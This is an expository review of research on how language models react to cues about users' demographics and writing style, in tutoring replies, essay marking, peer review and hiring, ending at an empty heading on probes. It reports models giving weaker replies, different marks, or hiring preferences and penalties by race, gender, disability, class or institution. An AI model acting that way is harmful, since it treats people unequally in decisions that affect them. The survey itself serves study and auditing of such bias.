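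Role-play cannot explain this, because the models had no character to play. Grammatical mistakes are also an unlikely cause, since the researchers had asked for correct English. A model might still have inferred the writer's education from the style and answered less carefully, but the study offers no evidence of this. One benchmark may exaggerate the effect. It scores short answers by their similarity to a reference answer, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer that repeats the plainer words of a rewritten passage. The personas that did badly were also most consistent across models on that benchmark (a correlation of 0.84), with almost no consistency on the multiple-choice common-sense questions (0.07).

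These results provide little evidence about real people who left school early because, as Truong and colleagues stress, the styles are a model's guess at how such people write.

### Weaker prompts and weaker writing

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests in which Chinese users asked a model to write something, translated them into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. Another model rated each prompt from 1 to 4 on aspects such as content, organisation, vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on one aspect was associated with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a model ten times larger.

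The replies did not reproduce users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but when a prompt had weaker content, organisation or vocabulary, the reply tended to be weaker in the same way. This is bad for people who use a model because they find it hard to write well in English. However, it could happen without the model inferring that they are less able, because a prompt that scores low on content has undeveloped ideas, which give the model less to work with. The quality scores are also approximate, since the model that assigned them agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55).

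### Hedged requests and direct ones

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied differences in wording that have little to do with fluency. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One used features linguists have found more common among women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and "we" in place of "I". The other was more direct, as men's language tends to be. Four models then answered both versions.

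The women-associated wording led to replies that were generally easier to read, with shorter words and a less formal style. The effects were clearest for emails and job applications and weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. They were also small, with reading level differing by about 0.3 grades for emails and 0.4 for job applications in a follow-up with GPT-4. According to the paper's summary, the replies were also shorter, but word counts did not differ significantly in the follow-up.

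That follow-up added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name did not significantly affect the complexity of the reply, but the effect of wording remained. This fits Tonneau and colleagues' finding that different cues for the same group can have different effects. It also makes it less likely that the models simplified their replies because they inferred that the user was a woman.

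Another possibility is mirroring, in which a model matches the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field first measured how well a property of the prompt, such as readability, predicted the same property of the reply. The prompt's property never explained more than 34% of the variation in the replies, and usually explained far less. Longer prompts even led to shorter replies. They then checked whether the replies were simpler because the models had copied hedges, tag questions and other features from the prompts. Copying explained only part of the difference, and only on a few measures. The women-associated prompts also contained far more politeness markers, but the replies to them were no more polite.

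These checks rule out complete mirroring, but they do not show how much of the gap mirroring explains. Replies vary for many reasons, including what the user needs to write about, and the gap between the two versions is only a small part of that variation. If two equally large groups differ by d standard deviations, the difference between them accounts for this share of the total variance:

**share of variance = d² ÷ (d² + 4)**

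A gap of d = 0.3 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in readability. The prompt's readability explained 8% of the variation in the readability of emails and 25% for job applications, so mirroring could in principle produce the whole gap. A better test would be to include both the prompt's readability and its version in one statistical model and check whether the version still made a difference.

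The rewriting also changed more than style. A request such as "Let's compose an email together" suggests a conversation, and in the researchers' example the reply offers to help and suggests a structure before giving the draft. If the measurements include these remarks, a reply can score as less formal even when the email is just as good. Human raters also rated the women-associated prompts as less realistic, at 3.35 out of 5 compared with 4.33 for the direct ones.

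Misreading probably doesn't explain this, because most of the rewritten prompts still asked for the same thing in fluent English. Simplifying the text to help the user is also a poor explanation, since the employer, not the user, has to read a job application. Matching the user's voice might still be useful in a letter the user will sign. A low estimate of the user's ability remains a possible explanation, but the experiment did not measure it.

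The model's wording could still lead other people to judge the user as less able, even if the model had made no estimate of the user's ability. Van Koevering and Field gave GPT-4 105 pairs of finished job applications and resignation letters and asked which author seemed more competent and which seemed smarter. GPT-4 usually called a tie. When it chose, it favoured the document from the direct prompt by 25 to 11 on competence and by 28 to 13 on intelligence.

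## Does the same piece of work get a different mark?

Unlike a tutor, who has to guess what a student can follow, a marker can read the student's work, so knowing who wrote it should add little or nothing to the marker's judgment. The writer's identity could still affect the mark when quality is hard to judge, because an unsure marker may rely on what they expect of the writer.

Human teachers seem to mark the same work differently depending on demographic cues. Quinn (2022) showed each teacher one of two versions of a child's story that differed only in the names it mentioned, such as Dashawn or Connor for the writer's brother. About 30% of teachers judged the Dashawn version to be at grade level or above, compared with 35% for the Connor version, according to The Hechinger Report. The gap nearly disappeared when teachers used a marking scheme with specific criteria.

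### Identical writing, different students

Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, summarises an early test of this kind that Warr, Oster and Isaac ran on ChatGPT in 2023. They submitted identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student's race, social class and school. Scores did not differ significantly between students described as Black and White, but they differed substantially between low-income or public-school students and affluent students at elite private schools.

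The researchers treat class and school as implied signs of race, and conclude that ChatGPT has an implicit racial bias. However, a model that responded only to income would produce the same gaps. Varying race and income independently would separate the two explanations.

The order of the prompts also affected the scores. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, the researchers' own paper, suggests that ChatGPT was inferring the user's intentions and adapting to them. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) also finds that earlier marking in a chat can bias later marks, and recommends marking each submission in a separate session.

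Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *genai is racist period*, used a subtler cue, the student's taste in music. They wrote two versions of a short, misspelled essay on "How I prepare to learn", one in which the student listens to rap and one in which the student listens to classical music, and asked for a score out of 100 and written feedback. Mishra (2024) reports in *Racist or just biased?* that the scores and the reading level of the feedback differed significantly. But taste in music also suggests age and class. It is also part of the essay's content here, so a marker might simply think that classical music is better for concentration.

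Mathematics should leave less room for such judgements. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two sets of six answers, each with four correct. In one set the student's family shops at an expensive store, and in the other at a cheap one. Eight models marked each set 30 times. Five models gave full marks every time, so they missed the errors and could not show any bias. GPT-4 Turbo gave the richer student about 2 points more out of 100, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave about 10 points more.

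Even these gaps are hard to interpret. In the published example, the richer student's answer is $23.03 and the poorer student's is $23.0. This may be a misprint, but if the prompts also contained it, the poorer student's work was slightly worse.

### The same essay, different feedback

Written feedback can reveal assumptions that a mark would not. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. They varied only a sentence describing the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino", and identified the words that became more common with each description.

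Their main measure is partly circular. They picked the 20 most distinctive words for each label, then counted how often those words appeared in the same feedback, so some increase was almost guaranteed. Comparing the lists with each other is more informative. Seven of the distinctive words for Hispanic students, including "English", "vocabulary" and "verb", are also on the list for English language learners, while none of the words for Black students are. The models apparently treated "Hispanic" as a sign of weak English, even though they were given the student's own writing.

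The models treated students labeled "Black" differently from students described as failing to meet academic standards. Feedback to the latter group used words like "unclear", "grammar" and "should" more often. Of 20 such words, 11 were *less* common in feedback to Black students than to White students. Black students got more praise ("powerful", "excellent") and less correction. Tan and colleagues compare this to some human teachers' habit of withholding criticism from minority students for fear of seeming racist. Withholding criticism could harm students who need it.

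The researchers requested feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which gives the model a reason to use the label. When they replaced the labels with names, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

### Marking non-native speakers

Most markers don't have a description of the student, but the essay may reveal the writer's background. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, tested whether this affects the marks. They analysed about 5,600 argumentative essays on six topics, taken from a public collection of over 25,000 that human markers had scored from 1 to 6. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed each writer's gender, guessed whether they were a native English speaker, and marked the essay.

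GPT-4o predicted gender for only 4% to 13% of the essays, depending on the topic, and was right for 86% to 96% of those. It predicted language background for nearly all the essays, with an accuracy of 75% to 87%. But on five of the topics, at least 92% of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate.

Gender made little difference to the marking, but language background mattered more. When GPT-4o had identified the background correctly, its marks for non-native speakers were on average 0.21 points further from the human marks than its marks for native speakers were. When it had not, its marks for non-native speakers were 0.04 points closer.

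Yang and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates how the scoring error varies with several things at once. A simple version would assume that correct identification changes the error by the same amount for everyone. They added an interaction term, which lets that change differ between native and non-native speakers. The difference was 0.50 points and statistically significant. The coefficients imply these average errors:

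| Writer | GPT-4o identified the background | GPT-4o did not |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Correct identification went with a smaller error for native speakers and a larger one for non-native speakers. A native speaker was correctly identified when their essay looked native, and a non-native speaker when theirs looked non-native, so in both groups the error was larger for essays that looked non-native. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4o marked non-native speakers unfairly because it recognised them as non-native.

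GPT-4o could produce this interaction without inferring anything about the writer's first language. The essays that are easiest to recognise as non-native probably contain more language errors, and GPT-4o may weigh those errors differently from human markers. A better test would keep each essay fixed and vary only what the prompt says about the writer's first language.

The errors in the regression can be positive or negative, but the paper does not state whether a positive error means the mark was too high or too low. The results therefore do not show that GPT-4o gave non-native speakers lower marks than they deserved. The interaction also varied by topic. It was significantly positive for three topics, significantly negative for one, and not significant for the other two. Two thirds of the non-native speakers wrote on a single topic, distance learning.

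Larger comparisons have similar limits. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) covers 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The model's scores varied with the writer's first language, even within the same proficiency band. But a band covers a range of abilities, so speakers of some languages may have written better essays than others in the same band. Researchers at the testing organisation ETS compared human and machine marks on more than 13,000 school essays. According to The Hechinger Report, the model behind ChatGPT penalised Asian American students more than other groups. But human markers have biases too, so the gap could come from their marks or the model's.

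### When should style count?

TOEFL measures English, so a marker should deduct marks for language errors. The model is unfair only if it deducts more from some writers than from others for the same errors. A science test's marking scheme normally excludes style, so any deduction for style is a mistake, even if the model applies it equally to everyone. Such deductions will also lower non-native speakers' marks more, since they tend to make more language errors, even if the model doesn't infer who they are.

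*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes bias in the automated marking of California's science test. Scoring models tend to give English learners marks that are too low when they show knowledge comparable to other students' but express it differently. Adding synthetic training examples reduced the bias against high-scoring English learners. The bias may have arisen because the original data contained too few strong answers from English learners, so the models had learned to treat their language as a sign of weak science.

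Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, varied style directly. They wrote answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote every answer with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. The content was meant to stay the same. Two models marked each version out of 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. The average deductions for essays were:

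| Change to the essay | LLaMA 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six deductions were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the average change for each model was about 0.1 points or less in either direction. Only one of the 12 comparisons in these subjects was significant, Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics, and with that many comparisons it could be due to chance.

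The theory of statistical discrimination predicts this difference between subjects if models use style as a proxy for quality, because a marker can check whether *x* = 4 whatever the wording but has no equivalent check for the strength of an argument. Another possibility is that style and content are harder to separate in an essay. Rewriting a careful argument in slang may make it less precise, in which case part of the deduction would be deserved.

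Jadhav and colleagues wrote the answers and set the reference marks themselves, with one mark per question rather than one per version. Independent markers working under the same instructions could have shown whether the rewritten essays were as good as the originals. The mathematics answers were also an easy test, because the models gave nearly all of them close to full marks. Style might matter more for a partly correct solution, where the marker has to decide how much the student understood.

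### Authors and universities in peer review

Some scientific journals and conferences now use language models to help experts review papers before publication. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the author's university changed the ratings of 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine models rated each paper from 1 to 10 with an author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. Most comparisons were ties, but every model favoured the higher-ranked university more often than the lower-ranked one. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the paper a better rating with the higher-ranked university in 25% of comparisons and a worse one in 7%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

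The researchers also calculated "soft" ratings, which average the possible ratings according to the probability the model gives each one. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B favoured the higher-ranked university in 4% of comparisons using final ratings and 69% using soft ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that later training hides the preference without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation. If naming the higher-ranked university raises a paper's soft rating from 6.10 to 6.14, the final rating is probably 6 both times, but the soft comparison still counts as a win for that university. The 69% figure therefore shows that the preference is consistent but doesn't measure its size.

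Even a small preference can change the decision on a paper near the acceptance threshold. QwQ 32B moved 7.9% of the accepted papers below the threshold when they came from lower-ranked universities and 3.2% when they came from higher-ranked ones.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the effect on ratings, using 402,500 GPT-4o-mini responses to ten published papers. The researchers attributed the papers to authors at Harvard, Stanford or two much less prestigious public universities. As an editor, the model gave papers attributed to the less prestigious universities quality scores about 1% lower. As a reviewer, it scored them 0.6% lower and recommended rejection 7.2% of the time instead of 6.7%, a barely significant difference. Average differences by race and gender were at most 0.3% of the quality score. The effects might be larger for weaker papers,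 since these ten had already passed review at a leading journal.

Gender effects were also small and inconsistent in *Justice in Judgment*. A pilot study, *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026), found a larger gap, in favour of women. Men and women solved programming tasks with a model's help, and other models then reviewed their code. The reviewers approved 70.6% of the women's code and 62.9% of the men's, although both groups' code was about equally correct. But the men and women submitted different code, so the reviewers may have preferred something about how the women's code was written. The study also had only 97 submissions, each reviewed 11 times, and its statistical test appears to have treated every review as independent.

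In peer review, some models generated explanations of how they used the affiliation. Macharla Vasu and colleagues quote one model's description of authors from Carnegie Mellon University as "a good sign", and another's treatment of the University of Lagos as a warning of limited resources. The author's record also had a strong effect. In at least a fifth of comparisons, each of the nine models gave higher ratings to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none, and the reverse was rare. This could reflect an inference about ability, since a long record is better evidence of skill than a university's name, but it could also reflect a simpler habit of associating status with praise.

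Howell and colleagues argue that such an inference would be unreasonable, because the papers were identical and so the university carried no information about their quality. That is true of the experiment, but the model didn't know that the papers were identical. A reviewer cannot check every measurement, and might take a good university as evidence that the authors did the work carefully. Resources do not seem to explain the pattern. They usually matter more in biology than in the social sciences, yet GPT-4o-mini's penalty as editor was larger in the social sciences (1.7%) than in biology (1.1%).

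## Are equally qualified job candidates judged differently?

Economists test employers for discrimination with correspondence experiments, in which they answer real job advertisements with invented applications that differ in a demographic cue but not in qualifications, and count the replies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) did this in Boston and Chicago, using names common among White or Black Americans. As Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names, and the rate for White names was 3.2 percentage points higher. In a larger experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

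Researchers test a model by putting the application in a prompt and asking for a decision. They can show the model the same application under both names, whereas a human employer who received it twice would notice. But as in any counterfactual audit, a gap between the decisions shows only that the cue affected them, not that the model estimated the candidate's ability.

### Candidates with measured qualifications

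In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) designed an experiment that also shows how much weight a model gives to each qualification. They used US government data to invent candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. They gave each candidate years of education and work experience, a grade average, levels for five general skills and, in some occupations, technical skills. GPT-4o helped turn these profiles into résumés, with past jobs described to reflect the candidate's skill levels. Each résumé had eight versions, one for each combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not disabled. A short block near the top stated these traits explicitly.

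Twenty instruction-tuned models and nine base models each made 70,800 choices between two candidates for a job. The two candidates always came from different profiles, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each demographic label from the effects of the qualifications. If two candidates are identical except for a label with coefficient β, the chance that the model picks the one with the label is

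**chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)**

For women, β was 0.119 in the instruction-tuned models, so the models would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man 53.0% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe this as choosing women 13% more often, because 53 is 13% more than 47. By the same measure, the models chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones (52.0% against 48.0%) and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones (48.3% against 51.7%).

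All 20 instruction-tuned models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates while others penalised them, so the 6% disability penalty is an average of opposing effects.

Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education. The models gave a year of education much less weight (0.122) than a year of work experience (0.522), so this advantage was equivalent to less than three months of experience and would mostly matter when two candidates were otherwise close.

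Human employers show a different pattern. In a review of 169 correspondence experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants, 41% fewer to disabled applicants and 4% more to women. These effect sizes are not strictly comparable with those for the models, because employers usually had to infer an applicant's race from a name and could call back both applicants or neither. The models were told each candidate's race and had to choose one of the two.

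### What instruction tuning changed

To find out where these preferences come from, Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions. All three effects were several times larger after instruction tuning, but they started close to zero. Converting the regression coefficients into chances between otherwise identical candidates gives:

| Candidates compared | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Reported increase in the effect |
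|---|---|---|---|
| Woman chosen over man | 50.6% | 53.2% | 396% |
| Black candidate chosen over White | 50.5% | 52.4% | 413% |
| Disabled candidate chosen over non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | 152% |

In absolute terms, instruction tuning moved these chances by about 2.5, 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points.

The base models also gave little weight to qualifications. The regression's variables together predicted almost none of their choices, so those choices were nearly random. Instruction tuning raised the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%, as we would expect if the models had only then begun to do the task properly. It is therefore fairer to measure whether the labels gained weight relative to the qualifications.

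After instruction tuning, the advantage of being a woman rose from the equivalent of 1.2 years of education to 1.3, and that of being Black rose from 0.9 years to 1.0, but the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. The changes go in the same directions when measured against any of the other four qualifications. So although instruction tuning increased the disability penalty in absolute terms, it made disability matter less relative to everything else on the résumé.

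### Two patterns that resemble statistical discrimination

Wang and colleagues found two ways in which the effect of a label depended on the rest of the résumé. First, good qualifications helped marginalised candidates more. Suppose a White, non-disabled man has a 50% chance against a rival. If his general skills rise by one standard deviation, roughly from average to the top sixth, his chance rises to 55%. With the same starting chance and the same improvement, a woman, a Black man or a disabled man would reach about 58%. An extra year of work experience also helped women and Black candidates slightly more, but helped disabled candidates slightly less.

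The second pattern concerns missing information. Candidates who had never worked had no employment section, and because the skills appeared only there, the model could not see those either. The regression for the instruction-tuned models gives these chances of being chosen over an otherwise identical candidate:

| Candidate | Both have work experience | Neither has work experience |
|---|---|---|
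| Woman, against a man | 53.4% | 52.4% |
| Black, against White | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | 48.2% | 47.0% |

The drop for Black candidates is not statistically significant in these models, although it is in the comparison with base versions.

Economists have described human evaluators who infer more ability from the same credential when a marginalised candidate holds it, perhaps because they think it was harder to earn. Other evaluators expect less of a group and rely on that expectation when they lack information about a candidate.

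The second pattern fits the results for disability. The models penalised disabled candidates more when they had less information about them, as the weighted average of group mean and individual score would predict. The pattern fits less well for women. When neither candidate had any experience, the models still favoured the woman, but less than when candidates had experience. Lower estimates of women's ability should have led the models to favour the man in that case, while higher estimates should have made their preference for the woman strongest. Low estimates could explain the weaker preference only if something else was raising women's chances at the same time.

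The first pattern does not follow from the simplest version of the theory either. In the weighted average, the return to a qualification is its reliability. Higher returns would mean that the models treat the skills on a woman's or a Black candidate's résumé as more reliable evidence than the same skills on a White man's, which is the opposite of what Aigner and Cain assumed.

The two patterns do not explain the disability penalty either. Wang and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning raised the log-odds of a disabled candidate with average qualifications by 0.037 by increasing the returns to those qualifications, and lowered them by 0.015 on average through the penalty for missing experience. Together, these changes should have helped disabled candidates slightly, but their log-odds fell by 0.053. The difference must come from a deduction that applies whatever the qualifications, which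 looks more like a separate threshold than an inference that better evidence could correct. This split is rough because it measures returns from a baseline of no schooling, and every candidate in the experiment had at least finished high school.

### Belief about ability, or a learned preference?

Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences reflect accurate beliefs about the groups. Their experiment recorded only choices, not beliefs, and the candidates were invented, so nobody can check how well they would have done the job. The researchers assigned qualifications independently of the labels, so gender, race and disability carried no information about skill in this pool, but the models had no way to detect this. An inference that was wrong for these candidates might be right for real applicants, or it might be a stereotype.

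The disability penalty may also have little to do with ability. US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that this requirement can raise the perceived cost of hiring them. A model could have learned to associate disabled candidates with that cost without inferring that they are less capable.

The models may instead prefer women and Black candidates because instruction tuning taught them to favour these groups, without any estimate of ability. Researchers had suspected this before. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported a bias against men in résumé scoring and called it "overdebiasing". *How to detect bias in large language models*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes an experiment that changed only names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The researchers who ran it also warn that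 post-training may have overcorrected.

A learned preference could produce both of the patterns above. Many people think that fair hiring means giving some preference to candidates from under-represented groups when choosing among well-qualified candidates. A model that had learned this rule would give a larger bonus to strong marginalised candidates and a smaller one to those with no visible credentials. This would look like statistical discrimination, even without the model inferring anything about the group's ability.

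The training data offer some support for this explanation. Olmo 3 is the only model family in the experiment whose training data are fully public, and Wang and colleagues searched the 110,295 safety examples among the roughly 2.2 million used in its instruction tuning. Gender came up in 5.8% of them, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The differences were larger among examples that argued for a group's equality. There were 34% fewer of these for disability than for gender, and 40% fewer than for race. If such examples teach a model to favour a group, disabled candidates should benefit least.

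This is suggestive at best, since it compares three groups in one family of models. A shortage of examples might explain why disabled candidates got no bonus, but not why the penalty against them grew. The examples also promote equal treatment, so a model that favours women after training on them has learned something that wasn't in them. Wang and colleagues also examined the internal workings of Olmo 3 and found that instruction tuning made the labels for women and Black candidates push the model towards choosing the person, and the label for disability push it slightly away. Both explanations predict these effects on the decision, so the finding doesn't distinguish between them.

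Researchers could better separate beliefs about ability from other reasons for a preference by asking for those beliefs directly, as the wage experiment by Bohren and colleagues did. They could have the model predict how well each candidate would perform, one at a time, and then choose between them. If the predictions were equal but the model still chose the woman more often, a belief about ability could not explain the choice. Researchers could also add highly reliable evidence to the applications, such as several years of measured performance in the same job, and check whether the preference persisted.

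### Names instead of labels

Gao and colleagues kept closer to the original correspondence experiments. They used about 6,000 real entry-level US job postings and created pairs of profiles identical except for the name. The model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screening. Each of 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, judged 24,024 pairs with one Black and one White name.

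The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, behaved like the human employers. It gave both candidates the same answer in most pairs, but it accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. It also favoured men over women by 1.92 points.

Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by between 0.2 and 5.8 points. These results are in the same direction as those of Wang and colleagues, although the cue and the task were different.

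Gao and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour White candidates in pre-training and that later training reverses this. Their evidence for the first claim comes from a single 2023 model, and they had no base models to test it on. Contrary to this account, the base models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues slightly favoured Black candidates and women. However, those models date from 2024 or later and were given race explicitly, so they may differ from an older model given names.

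Newer models do not consistently favour Black candidates more than older ones do. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no gap. Of two Llama models released a few months apart in 2024, the small one favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the large one by only 0.16, so neither the release year nor the developer is enough to predict the bias.

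### Opposite gaps that cancel out

The Bocconi University study *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) found that the average gap between men and women across many jobs can be close to zero even if a language model treats them differently in most of those jobs. Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented an early version as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*.

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random. The researchers then had models score the applications and suggest pay. On average, men and women received nearly the same scores, but women did worse in some occupations where most workers are men and better in some where most are women.

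The differences were small. The researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré, commenting on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), puts them at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations and 1.6% of recommended pay on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. They mattered more near the cut-off. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

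This could be an inference that a woman will make a worse roofer, or a judgement about who usually does the job. Most roofers are men, and a model that scores applicants by their resemblance to typical roofers would give women lower scores without estimating their skill. The word-association tests had the same ambiguity.

The models wrote different résumés for men and women. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender with 81% accuracy. A screening model may therefore respond to a gender cue that another model put in the résumé. Giving the writing model specific details of education and experience reduced some of the differences in the text, but did not remove every difference in how the applications were judged.

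Wang and colleagues did not find the same pattern. Their instruction-tuned models favoured women more in better-paid occupations, but not significantly more in occupations with a larger share of women. This may be because every candidate in their experiment came with detailed qualifications, so the models relied less on assumptions about who belongs in the job. The models penalised disabled candidates most in occupations where disabled workers are most common, the opposite of what they would do if they followed labour-market patterns.

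### Hiring tools that companies have used

All of these results come from experiments with invented candidates. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from real candidates to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by software from one company, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022.

The software used classifiers trained on gameplay, not a language model. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier then recommended the applicants who played more like the employees, without reading their résumés or names. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield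 Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, refers mainly to "AI" tools, which a reader in 2026 could easily take to mean chatbots.

Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which flags a job if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when they tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of tests. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

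As in the Bocconi study, the average over all jobs hid gaps within particular jobs. The Stanford figures show that a screening tool can produce racial gaps even when its input does not state anyone's race. If a company's current employees come mostly from one group, and that group tends to play the games in a particular way, style of play may become a proxy for race. But the figures do not show that the software treated equally able applicants unequally, because they compare different people, who may have played the games differently, whereas a correspondence experiment compares identical candidates. The study also did not test whether the games predict performance at work.

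### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of software. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found significant discrimination in a simulated screening, especially against Black men. They used language models for retrieval, which means ranking résumés by how closely they match a job description. Models used this way don't write answers, so training that teaches chatbots to avoid biased answers may not affect them. The contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors suggests that a chatbot's year of release also matters.

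Results can also depend on how a candidate's demographics are conveyed. In the Bocconi study, stating a candidate's gender did not always produce the same pattern as using a gendered name, and Tonneau and colleagues found much the same for advice. A line that gives race, gender and disability is a clearer signal than a name, and may also activate what the model has learned about discrimination rules. A name can suggest class or age as well as race.

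The amount of other information the model has about a candidate also matters. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate freelance software developers for projects in France. They combined 10,800 invented profiles with 16 project descriptions and varied skills, experience, daily rate, client ratings and other details independently of the name, which was European male, European female or Arabic male. The scores depended mostly on skills, experience and reputation, and differed very little between groups on average. We would expect this if identity matters mainly when there is little other evidence. But how much particular qualifications counted differed by group, as it did for Wang and colleagues, so names can affect scores even when the average gap is near zero.

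Finally, the form of the question affects how large a preference looks. Rounding can hide a small preference, as it may have done in the peer-review ratings, and a forced choice can exaggerate one. A yes-or-no answer changes only for candidates near the borderline, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of its pairs of Black and White names. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) reports that a forced choice can also depend on something irrelevant, the order of the two CVs. Wang and colleagues randomised the order to avoid this problem, and found no significant effect of position on average.

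An audit may find no gap because its test could not have detected one. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, argues that earlier studies rarely checked for this. An audit could check by planting a known bias, for example by instructing the model to favour one group slightly, and seeing whether the test detects it.

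## Is there an estimate of a person's ability inside the model?

Audits compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they cannot show whether the model estimates a person's ability while producing a reply. With an open model, researchers can also record the numbers it computes between the prompt and the reply. Suppose a quantity among them rises when users call themselves experts and falls when they call themselves beginners. If it also changes with the user's race or income, the model might be inferring ability from demographic cues.

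### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits a prompt into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called activations. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which updates them using information from earlier tokens. Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot model from 2023, has 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. A combination of these numbers may have an obvious meaning, though a single number rarely does.

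A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations. To build one for education, researchers record the activations from conversations with users whose education they know. They then fit the weights so that the sum is high for graduates and low for everyone else, and test the probe on new conversations.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs, to see whether its replies change. This works only if the model represents the trait along something close to a straight line. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), many traits meet this condition only partly, but that is often enough for steering.

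A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a user mentions a grandson and then asks how many kilometres there are in a mile. A probe could probably detect from the activations that the user is old, yet the model would give the same answer to a user of any age. Steering, in contrast, shows that changing the activations can alter the reply, but the model might never make that change on its own.

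Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, call a language model's internal representation of its user a "user model". Under their requirements, it should match the assumptions evident in the language model's replies, and changing it should change those replies.

### Reading a user's education from a conversation

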